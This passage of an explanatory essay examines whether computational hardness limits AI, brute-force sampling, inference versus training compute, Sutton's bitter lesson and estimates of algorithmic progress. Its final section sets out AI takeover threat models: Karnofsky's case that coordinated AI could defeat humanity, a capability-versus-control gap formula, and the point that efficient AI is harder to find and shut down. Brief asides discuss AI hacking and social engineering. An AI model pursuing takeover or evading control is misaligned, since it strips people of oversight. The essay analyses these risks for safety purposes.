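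Branwen disputes most of the other steps too. Hardness theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people with practical problems rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Researchers have still found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines painted on the floor.

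The third step leaves out how much agents can differ in speed on the same problem. Better code and specialised chips can yield gains of several orders of magnitude. The last two steps leave out how small advantages can accumulate. Branwen calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, and won about 99.8% of five-game matches. Myhrvold had cited chess and Go as games that AI had already mastered, although solving either game exactly becomes extremely hard as the board grows.

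The complexity argument is more convincing where an almost correct answer is useless. Codebreaking is the clearest case, because designers try to make ciphers that reveal nothing to someone with a nearly correct key. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow asks what a fast method for all these problems would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. But even a strong cipher offers limited protection. Branwen lists ways the US National Security Agency has got around ciphers, such as stealing keys and tampering with computers during delivery. An AI that couldn't break a bank's encryption might still trick an employee into revealing a password.

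Branwen's reply seems right as an objection to a general ceiling, but it doesn't show how powerful any particular AI would be. Branwen says that establishing limits on AI would require a much more detailed analysis, linking computing resources to performance on tasks, and that performance to consequences in the world. Hanson asks for much the same thing when he requests a production function.

### Two results from late 2026

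In October 2026, AI models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known assumptions about hard problems. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. If c were one tenth, every ten extra variables would double the minimum number of steps.

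OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly this many steps, ignoring a much smaller factor:

2^O(n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

The O stands for a constant multiple. The fraction log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any fixed c, the exponent falls below cn on large enough puzzles. The hypothesis is therefore false. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it, and those proofs no longer hold, though their conclusions may still be true. The algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, whose best exact method still takes about 2^n steps.

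The refutation makes no practical difference to 3-SAT either. Using the paper's own settings, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the algorithm's two versions is an exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has nearly 40,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. Fortnow expects no version will ever beat the 3-SAT programs people already use. So the refutation removed a reason to think better methods were impossible, but it didn't make any real search faster.

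The other result set a limit on how efficiently computers can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. This operation takes up most of the computation in modern AI models. The method taught in schools needs about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids. Over the decades, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it eventually to reach 2, since writing down the answer alone takes n² steps. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a method in October with an exponent of 2.25, or 9/4. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) then gave an independent account of it. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

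| Exponent | Steps for n = 10,000, ignoring constants | Effect of doubling n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (school method) | 10¹² | 8 times the work |
| 9/4 (OpenAI's result) | 10⁹ | about 4.8 times |
| 2 (the former hope) | 10⁸ | 4 times |

The constants that the table ignores may be large, so the new method might not be faster on the matrices that AI developers use. For the same reason, the limit doesn't determine how much faster today's software could become. Developers can also design models that need fewer or smaller multiplications. The proof limits only one operation, so an AI system could still become far more efficient without breaking that limit.

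### Buying performance with repeated attempts

Training makes a language model far more likely to find a good answer on each try than a random guess. If random guessing solves a problem once in 10²⁴ tries, as with the 80-bit lock, and a model solves it once in 1,000, then the model has supplied about 70 of the 80 bits and brute force needs to supply only the last 10.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

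1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and 99.3% with 500. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On a benchmark of real software faults, an open model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt system of the time, which used a stronger model, fixed 43%.

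The share of problems solved often rose fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in attempts, even though a model should quickly solve any one problem it has a reasonable chance on. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the slower rise in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). A benchmark usually includes some problems on which the model has only a tiny chance. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half the problems and a 0.01% chance on the rest. After 100 attempts, the model has solved nearly all of the first half and about 1% of the second. Further progress then depends on the second half, where each attempt is much less likely to succeed.

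Brute force also requires a way to pick out the right answer from many attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* could use automatic tests for software, but for some mathematics problems it had to choose by majority vote or by another model's scores. Those methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers.

An unreliable checker limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. A million attempts produce 1,000 right answers and 9,990 wrong ones that pass. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are right, and another million attempts would leave that share unchanged. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports that weaker models wrote more programs that passed a benchmark's tests but were wrong, so extra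 attempts couldn't always raise their accuracy to a stronger model's. If the checker measures only a proxy for what people want, repeated attempts can also produce answers that score well on the proxy but aren't what people want.

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, software that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. This lets a developer have a model try a great many problems and keep only the successes, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, as Szeider did for OpenAI's 3-SAT result. OpenAI's October release solved 372 major open problems, but Computational Complexity notes that this was under 10% of those attempted.

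A single success can be cheap. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models found the paper's core algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Even at $100 per million tokens, that would cost $1,400. The figure leaves out the cost of training the model and of its attempts at other problems. Most of the work had gone into making the model, since no budget would be enough to find a proof that long by guessing at random.

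Hacking attempts are often easy to check too, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. A plan to win an election or run a company may take months to show results, and luck can make a bad plan look good. Brute force should therefore improve AI's hacking sooner than its long-term strategy, at least when failed attempts do the attacker little harm.

### What o3 paid for its score

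In December 2024, results from OpenAI's o3 showed how expensive it can be to improve performance by adding compute. ARC-AGI, the first test in Chollet's series, consists of puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. An early version of o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving its failures. Estimates of the larger run's cost have ranged from about $3,000 to $30,000 per puzzle.

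A year later, the test's organisers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. The cost of that level of performance had fallen by a factor of between 250 and 2,500, depending on which estimate for o3 is right. The price of o3 limited its immediate usefulness, but in this case the brute-force result was an early sign of what a more efficient system would soon do cheaply.

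Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes a shift from using more compute in training to using more each time a model is run. On charts of the results, each equal step along the horizontal axis is typically a tenfold increase in compute. When the results form a straight line, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the one before, even though the line looks like steady progress.

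Training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to do equally well. But performance levels off as inference compute rises, and models with more training score higher at any level of inference compute.

Whether it is worth using less compute in training and more at inference depends on how often someone will use the model. Suppose a developer cuts training compute from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and each task then takes 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP instead of 10¹⁵. After nearly four billion tasks, the extra inference compute exceeds the saving in training. A company with a billion customers would soon reach that number, but a criminal group that needed a few thousand successful attacks would use far less compute overall.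 Brute force at inference therefore suits people who want a dangerous ability for a short time better than it suits most businesses.

### How much recent progress came from spending more?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of AI's recent progress came from using more computing power to answer each question. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length, with the model he assumed it was built from. He first estimated how much better the new model did with the same number of tokens, then how much it gained from using more.

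| Benchmark | Gain with equal tokens | Further gain from more tokens | Share due to more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the new model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older one, and its owner has to pay for them every time the model is used. The comparison covers only one pair of models. Dividing the credit between training and extra tokens is also somewhat artificial, because reinforcement learning taught the new model to make good use of long reasoning. The older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens.

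The organisation METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Time horizons had grown exponentially for years, and in December 2025 Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examined whether the cost per hour of human work had grown as well. Ord used a METR chart of performance against spending to estimate each model's hourly cost at its cheapest point and near its limit. Grok 4 cost $0.40 per hour of human work at its cheapest point and $13 near its limit. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer.

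Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses of AI would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He cautioned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of an older, expensive one.

Ryan Greenblatt (2026) replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons why the cost of an AI's work might rise. The task may be larger, in which case a person would also charge more for it, or the AI may cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Suppose an AI does a one-hour job for $4 and its successor does an eight-hour job for $32, while a human charges $120 an hour. The cost has risen eightfold, but both jobs cost a thirtieth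 of the human price. Greenblatt would count only a rise in that fraction as inference scaling.

He suspected that most of 2025's progress came from AI doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. He made an exception for some advances, such as those behind AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His graphs used invented data to explain the idea, so they weren't evidence of what had happened.

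Redwood Research later published an analysis of METR's data that supports him. For successful attempts at tasks near each model's time horizon, AI cost roughly 3% of what a human would, and that fraction had not risen as models improved. With spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months. Redwood also found a flaw in Ord's method. He divided the budget a model needed to reach its time horizon by the length of that horizon, but part of that budget went to much longer tasks. His method put GPT-5's cost at more than $10 for tasks of one to two hours, but its successful attempts at such tasks cost a median of $1.29.

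Counting only successes could make AI seem cheaper than it is, since models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks. But the fraction didn't rise over time even when the analysis included failures, so Redwood has the better case on the overall trend. Ord is still right that each individual model gains less from extra spending as it nears its limit.

A low cost is not reassuring when judging danger, because it leaves room to spend more. If AI does a task at 3% of the human price, its owner could spend about 30 times as much before a person became cheaper, and someone planning an attack might pay far more than that. The extra money might add little capability, though. Greenblatt guesses that where answers are easy to check, eight times the inference compute might double the length of task an AI can handle. If so, spending 30 times as much would let it handle tasks about three times as long.

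### Work that more chips can't speed up

Spending more also doesn't always produce results sooner. Suppose a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, and the rest can be split evenly across N chips. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible gain in speed:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

If 5% of a job is sequential, 100 chips finish it about 17 times as fast as one chip. Ten thousand chips finish it just under 20 times as fast, and adding more chips can't raise the speedup above 20.

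Blind search can run almost entirely in parallel, since no try depends on another. With 38 million of the machines from the first table, the 80-bit search would take a year. Repeated attempts by a language model divide up just as easily, but a single long attempt does not. A model normally generates each token based on the ones before it, so a chain of a million tokens at 100 tokens per second takes nearly three hours. Extra chips can run other chains at the same time, and some can speed up each token, but the tokens within a chain still have to be generated in order.

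Parallel copies of a model also share its systematic errors. If the model misinterprets a problem so badly that it has almost no chance of solving it, a thousand copies will mostly make the same mistake. Giving the copies different instructions or information can help, but the developer then has to know what to vary.

Work in the outside world often involves delays that more chips can't shorten. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a hacker may have to wait for an employee to log in. Suppose hacking a bank takes an AI 48 hours of steps, each depending on the result of the last, and the bank changes its passwords every 24 hours. Ten thousand copies of the AI working in parallel wouldn't finish before the passwords changed, but a system that completed each step in a third of the time would finish in 16 hours.

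## What does the bitter lesson say, and does recent progress bear it out?

Despite the limits of brute force, many AI researchers think that methods that use a lot of computation usually work best in the long run. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who later won the Turing Award. Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to exploit computation have proved "the most effective, and by a large margin".

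A general method, in this sense, is one that doesn't depend on what people know about a particular subject. Sutton names search, which tries out possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a program using data or experience. The alternative is to write human knowledge into the program, such as a chess player's rules of thumb. Sutton thinks that this always helps at first and that researchers find it satisfying. Later the improvements stop, and somebody gets better results with search or learning on a much larger scale, which is bitter because most researchers wanted the approach based on human knowledge to win.

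### Sutton's four cases

Deep Blue relied on very deep search to beat Kasparov at chess. Many computer-chess researchers had spent years trying to capture how people understand the game. According to Sutton, they were poor losers who complained that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play. About twenty years later, the same thing happened in Go. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by exploiting special features of the game, and all of that work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search well on a large scale. The winning Go programs also relied on learning, and played against themselves to learn to estimate which positions lead to a win.

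Sutton's speech example is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models that did much more computation, and the statistical approach won. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or simple shapes such as cylinders. Modern neural networks learn which features to detect, with only a few built-in assumptions, and perform much better.

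All four cases depend on the premise that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Sutton says most researchers work as though the compute available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve. Suppose a team spends three years writing rules that improve its speech program as much as eight times the compute would have. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a rival without the rules can catch up in four and a half years by buying newer machines. The team may then fall behind, because hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a program and make it harder to scale up.

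Cheaper computation explains only part of what has happened since. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the gain from Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, at 32-fold over ten years and the growth in compute for AI at about ten million-fold. Developers made up most of the difference by buying more chips and using chips designed for AI. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A yearly bill of $40 billion that grew fourfold each year would pass $2.5 trillion in three years. Sutton was relying on computation getting cheaper, which could continue for decades, but budgets can't grow this fast for nearly that long.

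### Two error curves

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton advises researchers to prefer methods that keep improving as compute grows. People sometimes draw a different and in some ways opposite conclusion from it, that efficiency doesn't matter because enough hardware will eventually make up for a poor method.

Suppose a hand-tuned program and a general program do the same task. With C units of compute, the hand-tuned program's error is C^−0.05 and the general program's error is 2 × C^−0.10. The general program has twice the error at one unit of compute, but its error falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger in magnitude.

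| Compute (units) | Hand-tuned program's error | General program's error | Compute the general program needs to match the hand-tuned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 | about 32,000 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 1 million |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.25 | about 32 million |
| 1 trillion | 0.25 | 0.13 | about 1 billion |

The curves cross where C^0.05 = 2, so C is 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. With 1,000 units, the hand-tuned program is about 32 times as efficient as the general one. With a trillion units, the general program is about a thousand times as efficient as the hand-tuned one. Sutton's advice amounts to choosing the general program, so he is recommending efficiency at the scale developers will eventually reach. Someone who believed that efficiency didn't matter could keep the hand-tuned program and buy more chips to run it.

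As with Yudkowsky's two minds, comparing the programs at only one level of compute can mislead anyone trying to judge which will become dangerous. With 1,000 units, the hand-tuned program looks both more capable and more efficient. Measurements at several scales would help but might not settle the question, because doubling the compute cuts one program's error by about 3% and the other's by about 7%, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy results. Either trend may also change at larger scales.

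The example also shows how much the lesson depends on Sutton's premise about compute growth. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer who starts with one unit reaches the crossing point in ten years. If it doubles every two years, that takes forty years. If growth stops at 100,000 units, the hand-tuned program stays ahead for good. Sutton doesn't say how long the "long run" is, which makes the lesson hard to refute and not very useful to someone deciding what to build this year.

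### How much do the winners search?

Chess and Go are not simple cases of brute force beating knowledge. Deep Blue examined 100 million to 200 million positions a second, while a human grandmaster may consider a few. But Deep Blue also contained a great deal of human knowledge, which Sutton's account leaves out. Its chips scored each position on about 8,000 features that its designers had chosen, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

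Go was too large for Deep Blue's approach. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly four billion lines of play instead of 1.5 million. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. DeepMind reported in 2016 that AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against the European champion Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. That version had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the leading professional Lee Sedol. This may be the best evidence for Sutton's view, since the program trained without human games was stronger.

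DeepMind then applied the same approach to chess with AlphaZero and in 2018 published the results of a match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

| Program | Positions examined per second | How it judged a position |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 100–200 million | features chosen by people |
| Stockfish (in the match) | about 60 million | features chosen by people |
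| AlphaZero | about 60,000 | a neural network trained by self-play |

AlphaZero used a more general method than Stockfish and examined a thousandth as many positions, yet it won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero probably did more arithmetic per second than Stockfish, because it had to run a large neural network for every position it judged, and it played on specialised chips. It had also trained for about nine hours before the match, with about 5,000 such chips generating practice games, which moved much of the computation from the game to the training. Whether AlphaZero was the more efficient player depends on whether one counts positions, arithmetic during the game, or all arithmetic including training. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its fast search, and the combination has led computer chess for most of the time since.

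### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people still supply the ingenuity, only in a different place. For example, the neural networks that label photographs use convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image. This human design choice helps the network recognize a cat wherever it appears in the frame. Brooks thought that making the network learn this from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

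Brooks also described a network that misclassified a stop sign with some tape on it as a speed-limit sign. A person wouldn't make that mistake, because they would see that the sign was red, but the network couldn't reliably recognise a colour under different lighting. Developers could fix this by collecting and labelling many more pictures. In Brooks's view, they would then be adding human knowledge just as much as if they had written the colour rule by hand.

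He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a method, including the people, the data and the electricity. He pointed out that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that Moore's law was slowing.

Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern vision systems keep, so the two men disagree partly about how much built-in knowledge a "general" method may contain. On convolution, the later evidence favours Sutton. In 2020, researchers at Google applied the transformer to images, building in much less knowledge about pictures than convolutional networks have. It did worse than those networks when trained on about a million images and better when trained on 300 million. The two curves above cross in the same way, but with compute in place of data. Brooks's argument about total cost has held up better.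 A robot or phone has a battery of fixed capacity, so it can't use a method that does better only with a thousand times the power.

### Are language models an example?

Sutton does not share the common view that large language models are the bitter lesson's greatest success. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use computation on a huge scale, but said that they also absorb an enormous amount of human knowledge from their training text, and that the supply of it is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be another example of researchers relying on human knowledge and losing. He also objected that a model trained on text learns what a person would say next, whereas an animal or a robot learns what happens when it acts.

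The objection applies best to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and gets feedback on whether its code ran or its answer was right, which is much closer to what Sutton recommends. Figures from Kaplan's December 2026 post suggest how much reinforcement learning can add. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, its reasoning model, but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The evaluations used different settings, so small gaps may not mean much.

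Language models now learn both from human text and by trial and error, two methods that Sutton contrasts. OpenAI's mathematical proofs of October 2026 came from systems that learned in both ways, so starting from human text has not yet held language models back as much as he seemed to expect. He could still be right in the longer run about systems that learn from experience alone.

### Three estimates of how fast methods improve

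If the bitter lesson is about methods that make good use of compute, one test is to compare how much of AI's progress came from compute with how much came from methods. Researchers usually express the contribution from methods as a yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and their estimates differ enormously.

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues for pretraining, a halving every eight months, is equivalent to about 2.8-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and other colleagues published in December 2025, combines results from many tests into one scale of capability and estimates about sixfold a year. This estimate uses the scores of finished models, so it includes gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

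*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the range of published estimates as 3 to 60 times a year. The top of the range comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 work on "catch-up" progress, meaning reductions in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Developers who are catching up have advantages the pioneer lacked, such as published methods and a stronger model whose answers they can train on. So catch-up can be very fast while progress at the frontier is much slower.

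The choice of estimate matters a great deal after only two years:

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers | Compute needed to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3-fold | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6-fold | finished models | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Scher, 2025 | up to 60-fold | matching existing capabilities | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

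If the highest estimate is right, a small laboratory could in two years afford to develop a dangerous ability that only the largest companies can afford today. The laboratory would still need a ninth of the original compute by then if the lowest estimate is right.

AI companies have their own figures, which may not be comparable with any of these. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at how they calculate rumoured gains of tenfold a year, and illustrates the method with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods in 2026. It estimates that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3. If it had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵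 to match the result, a gain of 2.5. The gains differ because some methods work better in larger training runs. The lower figure is the relevant one for whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips.

Outsiders can also miss ingenuity altogether. Keeping chips busy gets harder as they become faster and as developers connect more of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company whose chips run at the same share of their maximum speed as last year, but on a larger model. An observer would credit the company with more compute and no algorithmic progress, although its engineers may have worked very hard to keep that share from falling.

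### Improvements that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the most direct evidence on whether better methods and more compute can be separated. The researchers undid the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but together they produced only a 7.9-fold one.

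The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. The transformer's error fell faster as compute increased, like that of the general program in the two-curve example. Undoing several refinements made to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed how fast its error fell, so those refinements helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

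A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data also helped more at large scale. Early guidance from OpenAI suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times the data. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that it was better to increase both equally, by about 3.2 times each. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the results differ more as the models grow.

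Extending these trends to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP typical of notable models in 2023 gives the following gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | no |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | mostly |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that grow with scale account for 88% of the total. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues. Better data or other changes outside the experiments may explain the gap. The extrapolation also runs from models with millions of parameters to training runs many thousands of times as large, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the figure of 352. Researchers have put far less effort into tuning LSTMs at scale, so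 the LSTM slope could understate how well they scale.

If the finding is roughly right, it changes what a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means. The paper gives the example of a developer who uses the same design every year, a transformer that runs only part of itself for each token, but trains it with more and more compute. The developer's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Since compute budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, some of the historical "algorithmic progress" may be due to growth in compute rather than better algorithms.

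This is good evidence for the careful version of the bitter lesson, because the most valuable change was a general method whose advantage increased with compute. Developers with very small training runs gained less from a decade of better methods than from the 32-fold improvement in chips. Since a method's advantage can grow with compute, researchers without much compute could discard the next important method because it looks mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test.

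For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. The test consisted of ten fairly easy benchmarks, and recipes might have mattered more in larger runs. Still, people produced much of the gain by collecting text more widely and filtering it better. Brooks would say that this is another way of building in human knowledge, and he would have a point, although a filter that works on any subject is far more general than a list of chess principles.

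### What Anthropic says about its own progress

Most of this research covers public models from several years ago. In December 2026, Kaplan gave a rare account of more recent progress inside a leading company, writing that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that better training methods let a model reach a higher level with the same compute or less, according to the Liberty Times's Chinese-language report *AI can get stronger without just piling up chips* (2026).

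For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Most of 2026's Claude models therefore used less than five times the compute of a much weaker model from three years earlier. Fourfold growth each year would have raised training compute 64-fold over that time. By contrast, in the period up to 2023, compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude and efficiency by a little over four, by the figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, so compute accounted for about 60% of the progress.

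The statement covers only "most" models, and in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish has confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But Nesov also thinks a larger model may have helped train some of the smaller ones, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic counts the larger model's compute. If it doesn't, the smaller models would look more efficient than they are.

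If outsiders have overestimated training compute, they have also underestimated efficiency. For example, if a model used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and analysts assumed 2 × 10²⁶, they would judge its methods to be a quarter as efficient as they were. Estimates of efficiency growth, such as sixfold a year, depend partly on such guesses, so the true rate for recent models could be higher.

OpenAI's recent figures don't settle the matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the company's results for 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Since February 2026, the models' loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs, better methods or better data could each have caused this. Radar Digital also notes that measures of capability haven't sped up as much.

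Anthropic's account contradicts the crude reading of the bitter lesson, in which the company with the most chips wins and methods matter little. Whether it also contradicts Sutton depends on what the better methods are, and Anthropic has not published them. If they are general techniques that work better with more compute, like the transformer, they are what he told researchers to look for. If they are mainly carefully chosen data and tricks for particular subjects, Sutton would predict that they will stop helping as compute grows, and Brooks would see them as support for his view.

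A company may also need much more compute to develop a model than to do the final training run. A chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 70 million hours to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, under 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, but some pays for the experiments that show which methods work. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

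Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, quadrupling research compute alone makes progress about 1.9 times as fast, quadrupling labour alone makes it about 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up in research to help from AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The exponents are assumptions, but if research compute matters even roughly this much, part of the progress Kaplan credits to better methods also came from compute, which Anthropic used to find those methods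 before it trained the models.

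## Which quantity matters for an AI takeover?

An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. Whether they could do so depends on their combined capability compared with what people can do to stop them. Inefficient systems could still succeed, just as an army can win a war while using ten times as much ammunition as its enemy.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a plain version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He sets aside whether AI systems would ever want to attack people and asks whether, if they worked together to attack, they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks they could, and that anyone who agrees should already be worried, because very few things on Earth could end civilization if they tried.

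*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes the comparison as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that could have serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. Nobody has a unit for measuring either, so the paper treats the formula as shorthand. The gap between the two can grow without becoming dangerous if the safeguards have enough margin, and a gap that stays the same may already be too wide. Better computer security raises the threshold at which the gap becomes dangerous, and letting AI run a country's power stations lowers it.

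Efficiency doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects both terms. More efficient AI systems can do more with the same chips. They are also harder to control, because people can find and switch off a huge data centre much more easily than a few computers in an office.

### A population of copies

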